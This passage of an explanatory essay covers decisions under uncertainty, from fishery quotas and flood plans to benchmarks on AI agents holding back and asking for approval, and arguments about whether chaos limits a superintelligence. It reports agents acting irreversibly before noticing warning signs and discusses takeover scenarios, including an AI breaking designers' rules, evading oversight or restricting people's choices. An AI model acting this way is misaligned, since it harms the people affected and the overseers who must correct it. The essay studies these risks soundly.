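3. Search the results for the conditions in which each plan misses its goals.
4. Revise the plans to cope with those conditions, for example by adding steps that depend on new information, and simulate them again.
5. Show the remaining trade-offs to the people responsible, who make the choice.

If the goal in the fishery is to earn at least 20 whatever the stock, the medium and low quotas pass and the high one fails. If the goal is at least 40, no quota meets it in every case. The method therefore still requires judgement, but about goals rather than probabilities, and people may find goals easier to discuss.

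Managing the Colorado River, which supplies water to 40 million people, is among the largest applications of techniques for choosing actions when models disagree. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river's main dams, first tried these techniques in a 2012 study. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) says they suit the river because its drought has been unexpectedly long and severe and projections of its flow vary widely. The current operating rules expire at the end of 2026. According to McNeece's *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators* (2026), the agency compared five possible replacements in about 1,200 simulated futures. It counted how often the reservoirs stayed above chosen levels (ENR, *Reclamation Draft EIS Maps Post-2026 Operations for Colorado River Dams*).

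The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026) reports that even unprecedented cuts in water use might not stabilise the reservoirs in the driest simulated futures. The agency also proposed making the new rules temporary, so that it could learn from using them.

Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports critics' objection that the flow estimates don't allow for future scarcity caused by climate change. If they are right, the simulations make every plan look safer than it is, because the share of futures in which a plan succeeds depends on which futures the analysts include. The analysis also didn't produce an agreement. In January 2026, talks among the seven states that share the river had stalled, and the draft named no preferred option, to leave room for a deal. The new rules haven't taken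 effect, so nobody can yet say whether the method led to better ones.

### Keeping options open

Adaptive pathways add a timetable to this kind of planning. Planners work out when each defence will stop being good enough, then subtract the time needed to replace it to get the deadline for a decision. They monitor conditions and move the deadline if the defence seems likely to become inadequate sooner or later than expected.

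London's flood plan is designed to be revised as conditions change. On current projections, the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates across the river, will need to be upgraded or replaced by 2070. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* says the agency monitors sea level, the condition of flood defences and other indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. According to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first full review brought the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier forward from 2065 to 2050, and the decision on the barrier itself from 2050 to 2040.

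The 2012 plan had favoured two options for the barrier. The review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were now much closer, so the agency kept them all open. The agency will also stop using the barrier against smaller river floods from a set date, which should make it last longer and give the agency more time. The review shows that planners can revise such a plan before a crisis, though it can't show how much flooding the revisions will prevent. It also exposed a weakness of deadlines, which can be set too late if planners underestimate how long the work takes. The agency had allowed five years to plan the upgrades downstream of the barrier and now allows 10 to 15.

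The benefit of being able to change course later is called option value. In the fishery, suppose payoffs build up evenly over ten years and the stock is equally likely to be collapse-prone or resilient. Keeping the medium quota throughout is worth 40 on average. If the manager can tell from five years of catches which stock it is, switching to the low quota for a collapse-prone stock or the high quota for a resilient one raises the average to 50, so the option to switch is worth 10. A manager who starts with the high quota loses this option if the stock collapses first. When option value is included, the high quota is the best choice only if the chance of a collapse-prone stock is below about 11%, instead of 20%.

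### Learning by deliberate experiment

In that example the manager learns by waiting, but real catches may not show which model is right. Adaptive management, which C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed from the 1970s, therefore treats policies as experiments. Managers write down rival models, choose actions for which the models predict different results, measure what happens and change the policy accordingly. For example, a manager might fish similar areas at different rates and compare them.

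In *Governing for Learning*, Johnson and Pine describe the setting of duck-hunting limits in the United States as a rare lasting success. Since 1995, officials have given weights to several population models, compared the models' predictions with what happened each year, and updated the weights before setting the next rules. If two models start with weights of 50% each and a count is twice as likely under one as under the other, the weights become 67% and 33%. Managers also learned that their goal of maximising the number of birds shot over the long run was the wrong one, because hunters cared more about taking part and enjoying it.

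Most attempts at adaptive management fail before anyone learns from them. *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) reviewed 25 planning exercises and found that only seven led to large experiments, two of which were well designed. *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (Walters, 2007) reviewed more than 100 attempts and judged most to be failures because no experiment began.

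Walters gives several reasons. Agencies kept refining their models in the hope that more detail would make an experiment unnecessary. They considered experiments too costly, or too risky for rare species, and would not pay for the monitoring. Some researchers and officials saw experiments as a threat to their own programmes, and decision-makers didn't want to admit uncertainty. Johnson and Pine add that public agencies tend to reward consistency and punish people who admit an earlier decision was wrong. They recommend adaptive management only for decisions that recur, that managers largely control and that better knowledge could improve. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* notes that the few successes its author knew of all closely involved fishermen or other affected people.

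Small pilots can also mislead. Walters and Ray Hilborn proposed cutting the catch of sockeye salmon throughout Canada's Fraser River to see whether the stock would rebuild. Government biologists preferred to change the number of spawning fish at one or a few sites. Walters argues that such a small test would have been misleading, because salmon might recolonise empty spawning grounds only when numbers rise across the whole river. Recolonisation can add many fish. A few thousand pink salmon appeared in one upriver tributary of the Fraser in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to the upper river.

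### Disagreement as an alarm

An AI system can run several rival models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that its situation is unfamiliar. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tests this on networks that outline brain tumours in scans. When the researchers severely distorted or blurred the scans, disagreement among three networks rose by 23–31%, while the confidence of a single network barely changed.

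Disagreement between models can fail to warn of errors where a warning matters most. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) examined five copies of a model that predicts how a simulated robot will move. For actions like those of a trained robot, the copies disagreed more where their errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (a perfect match would be 1). For random actions, the correlation was only 0.03. Disagreement remained informative in two other families of models, so designers have to test each family.

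Vakalis also found three models that could identify the robot's current state but predicted the effects of actions less accurately than assuming no effect would have. Agreement among such models on an action is no reason to take it.

Language models often make the same mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A single dissenting model may therefore be a better reason to consult a person than a majority is to go ahead, though these consultations would often be unnecessary.

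### Holding back and asking

Disagreement is useful only if it changes what the AI system does, such as by leading it to decline to act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks. The model should act in one version of each task, while the other version has a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing fact or conflicting evidence. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Choosing at random whether to act would succeed in at most 25%. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have held back.

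The models were no better at holding back when a mistake would change something than when they only had to write a report. Some cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the warning sign appeared partway through a task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already shown it to the model. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, but newer models aren't always better at holding back. Recent generations of Claude and Gemini improved, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at holding back.

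Handing a decision to a person has similar problems. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) found that ten models were 17 to 63 percentage points less likely to take an action that couldn't be undone than an otherwise similar one that could, although some of the paired actions also differed in other ways. But every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a description of the action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

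When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules, they made the right decision at least 97% of the time. Developers should therefore write down which actions need approval instead of leaving the model to decide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an AI ask a person for approval when the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a limit. The last two conditions are especially useful in a complex system because they can be applied without a forecast, although someone still has to decide what counts as irreversible. In Pochampally's study, three people who labelled the test cases were unanimous on only about half of them.

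### Reversible steps

Some AI systems prepare to undo their own work. SagaLLM, described in *POLAR* (2026), plans a compensating action for each step in advance and carries these actions out in reverse order if the task fails. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found that the ability to reverse decisions was the rarest feature, and that the ability to undo outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

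In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 software tools that agents use into five classes by how fully someone can undo their effects. An undo can be exact only if there is a full record of the earlier state, someone has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In their experiments, undoing an action could itself do damage. Restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later changes, and removing a table that an agent had added to a database also deleted a row that someone else had put in it.

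They then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when a gate based on these classes would have asked for approval. In 29 runs they could link a successful attack to a particular action, and the gate would have paused all 29 of those actions for approval. A simpler rule that distinguishes reading from writing would have paused 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times.

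All 11 additional catches, which seem like a large gain for little extra trouble, came from treating web visits as a way for data to leak out. A replay can't show what people would have approved. The classes are also uncertain, since a reviewer's ratings matched the original ones for only 75 of 148 tools.

### Limits, stages and stops

There is less evidence for the other safeguards. No controlled trials seem to have compared AI agents with and without limits on scale and speed, staged deployment or automatic stops in a real complex system. Andon Labs limited what its agents could lose by giving each of its 15 AI-run businesses only $1,000, but it had no comparison group with larger budgets.

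Staged deployment means starting with a few users and adding more if nothing goes wrong. A small first stage can miss rare faults and effects that appear only at full scale. For example, a route app retrained every night may stabilize when it is the only one, but not when five are retrained together. Developers therefore have to keep monitoring the system after the last stage, and they need a way to return to an earlier one.

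The five-second trading pause of 2010 is an encouraging case for automatic stops. The exchange had set the trigger in advance, so nobody had to recognise the crash while it was happening. But a stop has to leave the system in a safe state. A shopkeeping agent can simply stop ordering, whereas the plasma in a tokamak may collapse if its controller switches off. An agent that halts after cancelling a flight but before booking another leaves the traveller worse off than if it had never started. It is better to check that a replacement exists and reserve it if possible before cancelling.

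### Paralysis, missing scenarios and the Bayesian reply

Cautious rules can prevent action because of a single improbable model. Suppose the fishery example also included a fourth model, in which any fishing leads to a loss of at least 80, and a fourth option, closing the fishery, which leads to a loss of 20. A manager who compares only the worst payoffs would then close the fishery, however improbable the new model is. Inaction can also do harm, as it did when Canada closed its cod fishery and people lost their jobs. An AI system can also ask for approval too often. The gate that Waghmare and Sufi tested made about 1.6 requests per harmless run, and people who receive that many may start approving them unread.

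Minimising the largest regret is less cautious, but it also depends on which scenarios are included. Suppose we add an extraordinarily productive stock to the example with the original three quotas, with payoffs of 200, 60 and 40 for the high, medium and low quotas. The medium quota's largest regret rises from 30 to 140 and the low quota's from 50 to 160. The high quota's stays at 130, so the rule now selects the high quota, even if hardly anyone believes such a stock exists.

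Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that evidence should update, reply that averaging over the models avoids both problems. Far-fetched scenarios then receive little weight. With equal weights on the three original stocks, the medium quota has the highest average payoff, at 43, compared with 35 for the low quota and 10 for the high one. The same calculation can include option value.

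They can add that the weights needn't be exact. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) shows that the loss from using a wrong probability typically grows with the square of the error. If there are only the two extreme stocks and the manager can't switch later, a manager who believes the chance of a collapse-prone stock is 15% when it is really 25% chooses the high quota and loses 7.5 on average. If the chance is really 50%, the same choice loses 45 on average.

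This reply is convincing when decisions recur and results soon show which models deserve more weight, as with duck hunting. It is weaker when the record isn't enough to distinguish the models until the damage is done, or when all the models share a mistake, because no weighting can include a model that nobody has thought of.

The two approaches can be combined. Testing the quotas against each stock shows that the medium quota is better if the chance that the stock cannot sustain the high quota is above 20%, or about 11% if the manager can switch later. The manager then needs to judge only whether the chance is above or below that threshold. If reasonable estimates fall on both sides, the medium quota is safer, because wrongly choosing it loses 30, while wrongly choosing the high quota loses 120 and perhaps the stock itself. Designers can build the same test into an AI system, so that it takes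 an irreversible action by itself only when every reasonable estimate favours that action, and otherwise takes a smaller step or asks a person.

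## Whether unpredictability would limit a far more capable AI

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits some skills even for a superintelligence. By superintelligence they mean an AI with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They conclude that there can be no intelligence like the one the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and to which nothing in the future was uncertain. Their argument bears on whether a far more capable AI would need less caution because it could work out what its actions would lead to.

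Heninger and Johnson challenge the assumption that AI has ample headroom, meaning that it could far outperform people at almost everything. An AI can't do much better than people at noughts and crosses, because most people already play it perfectly. Heninger and Johnson think headroom is also small when a task is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Their main example is forecasting a chaotic system beyond its prediction horizon. Averages often remain predictable, but in some chaotic systems they change chaotically too.

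### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out such a ceiling for a ball that bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. The disks have a radius R of 2 centimetres and are at least L = 5 centimetres apart. Compare two paths that start a tiny distance e apart:

1. The paths meet the curved edge of the first disk at slightly different points, where the angle of the surface differs by at least e/R.
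2. A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so the bounce doubles this difference. The two paths now diverge at an angle of at least 2e/R.
3. By the time they have travelled the distance L to the next disk, they are at least 2Le/R apart.

With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² metres, or about 2.4 centimetres, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it. Someone who could place the ball only to the nearest millimetre could predict about two bounces, so placing it ten million times more precisely adds only about ten.

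The figure of 12 bounces is uncertain. Heninger says that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to locate the ball more precisely than an atom's width. But quantum uncertainty matters less for heavier objects, and for an 80-gram pinball it would limit prediction only at around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces. The constant jiggling of atoms in the ball and disks might limit prediction sooner, but even 22 bounces is a short forecast.

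### What skilled players do instead

Heninger concludes more broadly that nobody can plan a consistently successful strategy without being able to predict what will happen. Yet Heninger concedes that some people are extremely good at pinball. Professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers.

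That concession undermines the broader conclusion. The 12-bounce limit applies to a ball that nobody touches, so it doesn't tell us how well a player who keeps hitting the ball can score. Suppose a player hides an electromagnet under the table, measures the ball's path to a tenth of a millimetre and can push it sideways by up to a millimetre before each bounce. If the ball hits the disks nearly head-on, the error is still under a millimetre at the next bounce, so the player can correct it every time and keep the ball between two disks indefinitely. Controllers use the same principle to hold chaotic systems near a chosen state. An arcade would forbid the magnet, but an AI acting in the world might not keep to the rules its designers had in mind.

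An AI can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable details. For example, a city that builds a high enough flood wall doesn't need to know which winter the storm will come. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that a superintelligence asked to solve a problem would propose this kind of plan.

Another commenter objected that Heninger and Johnson had treated two separate questions as one: whether an AI could know everything and whether it could far outperform people. An AI that did the work of ten trillion clever people, each thinking 100 times faster than normal, still couldn't forecast next month's weather, but it would have an enormous advantage. Even a small advantage adds up. Suppose two companies compete for 1,001 contracts, and one has a 55% chance of winning each. Nobody can be sure who will win a particular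 contract, but the stronger company has a more than 99.9% chance of winning most of them.

These replies have limits too. Steering a chaotic system takes continual correction, so an AI that loses contact with the system loses control of it. People or other AI systems may also be steering the system towards their own goals. If they react faster than the AI, they can cancel a small push from it before the effect grows, even if they are less intelligent.

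### Which arguments about AI risk depend on foresight

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) goes through arguments about advanced AI and asks what chaos would change. Its clearest case is a story in which an AI with no access to the outside world makes a remark to its keeper. The remark slightly alters the keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, and a long chain of events ends with factories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because somewhere along the chain the outcome would depend on something chaotic. But few people's worries about AI rest on that story. The other arguments fare as follows:

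| Argument | What chaos changes, according to AI Impacts |
|---|---|
| AI could far outperform people at most tasks | Some forecasts have a low ceiling, but AI would still have an advantage |
| Computers could reach human-level intelligence by simulating a whole brain | Harder, and perhaps impossible |
| AI could control people by simulating how they would respond | Harder |
| Agents that can't communicate could cooperate by predicting each other | Possible only where chaos doesn't decide what the other agent does |
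| AI could speed up human thought by predicting what neurons will do next | Not ruled out, because very short forecasts are enough |
| AI with almost any goal would seek certain things along the way | May add one more, a less chaotic world |

The entry on brains is weaker than it seems. Chaos would make a simulated brain diverge from the original, in some respects within a second, but the simulation might still be just as intelligent. AI Impacts suggests that the brain may need chaos for some of its abilities. A LessWrong commenter replied that a random number generator could do anything useful that chaos does, since chaos has no predictable benefit beyond randomness. Developers have also built very capable AI without simulating a brain, so the difficulty of simulating one now matters less.

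The argument about manipulation is also only partly reassuring. Chaos may prevent an AI from planning someone's behaviour in detail weeks ahead, but con artists manipulate people without simulating their neurons, by watching how the victim responds and adjusting.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that intelligence matters less for long-range goals, where even the best planners rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people using narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb also takes skill, and that the Swedish pattern could arise because leaders need other qualities, such as charisma. It expects the superintelligence's advantage to be smaller than many people think,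 but not close to zero.

AI Impacts adds that it is hard to prove that a real system with many variables is chaotic, and that people can sometimes redesign a system to remove the chaos or choose which chaotic pattern it follows. So fewer systems are truly unpredictable than are chaotic.

### Could AI plan an economy?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, which market prices reflect. Acemoglu (2023) asked whether AI could now make central planning more efficient than markets. Sunstein (2024), a law professor, argues in *The AI Calculation Debate* that AI faces the same problem as human planners. He says AI could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the 2008 election, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become world famous. He attributes this to "an absence of adequate data" rather than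 randomness.

Sunstein is not generally sceptical of algorithms. He cites a study in which only 10% of judges did better than an algorithm at deciding whom to release before trial (Harvard Law School, *What AI's good at and what it's not*). But *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Sunstein, 2023) argues that AI struggles in complex systems, for several reasons. The three that matter most for planning are missing data, social interaction, and preferences that people hide or have not yet revealed. The evidence for some of these is stronger than for others.

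The claim about missing data holds up well. In the Dutch contest to predict births, people's answers about whether they wanted children improved predictions a lot, while records of more people barely helped. But this also shows that forecasters can sometimes collect the missing data. Even a coin toss, another of Sunstein's examples, is predictable if forecasters know the throw precisely enough. In 2007 Persi Diaconis and colleagues described a machine that tosses a coin so regularly that it always lands the same way up.

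Social interaction is a deeper obstacle. The Music Lab experiment showed that even complete data on the songs and the listeners would not have been enough to predict each group's hits. But a planner doesn't have to make every forecast at the start, and may be able to design the system so that early luck matters less.

Preferences are hard to learn partly because people may not report them honestly. Asking people what they want improved the Dutch forecasts, but those people had nothing to gain by lying. If a planner allocates steel according to what factory managers say they need, the managers have a reason to exaggerate. More computing power can help a planner spot some exaggerations, but it can't reveal preferences people haven't formed yet.

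AI's current record counts against the most pessimistic reading of Sunstein. AI systems have roughly matched superforecasters at predicting world events a few months ahead, including elections and other results of social interaction. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* reports that Sunstein accepts that AI might give accurate probability ranges even for complex systems, but thinks some of those ranges will never narrow much. These forecasting results are consistent with that view. They also offer some support for Hayek, since no entry in ForecastBench did significantly better than copying the market price.

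An AI might still plan by feedback. An article from the University at Buffalo quotes the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who argues that AI can manage complex systems through "intensive feedback loops" and so replace market signals, which would avoid the need for long forecasts. But markets also work by feedback, as when a shop runs out of bread and orders more the next day. An AI planner would need signals at least as fast and reliable as prices. It might get them within a single company or a power grid, but a whole economy responds slowly and people adapt to the plan. Sunstein's argument is therefore strong against a five-year plan fixed in advance, but weaker against an AI that manages a small part of the economy and corrects itself daily.

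### The claim that general AI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much stronger claim in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that AI with general human-level intelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. They say that human intelligence comes from a complex system, that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system.

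Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that unpredictability would limit even a far more capable AI, because complex systems are non-ergodic. In a non-ergodic process, the average over many possible histories differs from what happens over time in a single one. Their example is a bet that multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. Average wealth across many gamblers rises by 5% a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A learning program needs new cases to resemble its training data, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems keep producing cases that don't.

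Non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to model. In Landgrebe and Smith's own example, simple arithmetic is enough to calculate both averages and work out how to bet. A gambler who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round typically gains about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such simple cases don't generalise to real complex systems. They are right, but they still need a separate argument that useful models of those systems can't be built.

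The computer scientist William Rapaport doubts that Landgrebe and Smith have proved artificial general intelligence impossible. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he points out that they show at most that existing mathematics can't model the brain completely, whereas Turing proved that no program of any kind could solve the halting problem. He also asks why a model has to be complete. People get by in a complex world with partial knowledge, and an AI might too. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe a weather forecast as a partial emulation of the weather, and such forecasts are useful for more than a week.

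AI progress has overtaken several of Landgrebe and Smith's predictions. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that no machine could master human conversation, partly because nobody could collect enough data to train it. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5, instructed to act like a human, 73% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they could recognise a weak imitation. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a smaller Finnish test, in which the researchers expected the Finnish language and culture to give the program away. Judges were right in 17 of 36 conversations, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

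Landgrebe and Smith said AI could not master conversation in its full generality, and short chats don't prove that it has. But Smith's *LLMs and practical knowledge* (2024) also listed tasks at which AI had had no success and, Smith believed, never would, including reading medical scans, managing a company and anything creative. Smith expected AI to fail at scientific discovery too. Kristina Lång and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that, in a Swedish trial, AI-supported breast screening found at least as many cancers as the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading work. AI has since helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Smith's doubts about AI managing a company have held up better so far, since the shops and small businesses that Andon Labs gave to AI agents mostly lost money.

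Landgrebe and Smith object that AI does well on tests because the answers have leaked into its training data. This is a real problem. When OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had repeatedly failed in a popular programming test, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a flawed test doesn't show that AI lacks the ability, but they predict that AI will fail on continually renewed tests with material it has never seen. AI has not failed at forecasting contests, which are tests of this kind because their questions are about future events.

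### Limits for the AI and for its designers

Unpredictability would still prevent a superintelligence from setting off a long chain of events with one subtle act and relying on the result. To steer a society over many years, it would have to keep observing and intervening, which would give people repeated chances to notice and cut off its access. Those chances would offer little protection if the AI acts faster than people can check it, or if it can reach its goal in a few steps that work however events unfold.

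An AI might also try to get rid of unpredictability. AI Impacts notes that anyone who makes plans has a reason to prefer a less chaotic world, and compares this with planned cities and forests, which tend to be simpler than those that grow by themselves. A planner that finds people hard to predict could restrict their choices instead of improving its forecasts.

The same limits apply to the people who build AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, suggests that their argument is stronger against formal guarantees of AI safety than against AI itself. People often build things they don't fully understand, but they can't prove how those things will behave in a world they can't model.

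Unpredictability rules out guarantees that cover all of an AI's effects, but narrower guarantees are possible. For example, engineers may be able to prove that a program can't spend more than $100 without approval, though not that spending the $100 will do no harm, because only the spending limit can be proved without forecasting the market. Designers can therefore choose designs whose safety depends on as few predictions as possible.

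A wrong prediction can be more dangerous for an AI's designers than for the AI. An AI that seeks an advantage over people can fail many times if each failure does it little harm, but its designers may be unable to recover if it succeeds once. Designers who can't foresee what a system will do therefore have more reason to limit its access before they deploy it, even if the system can't foresee the results either.
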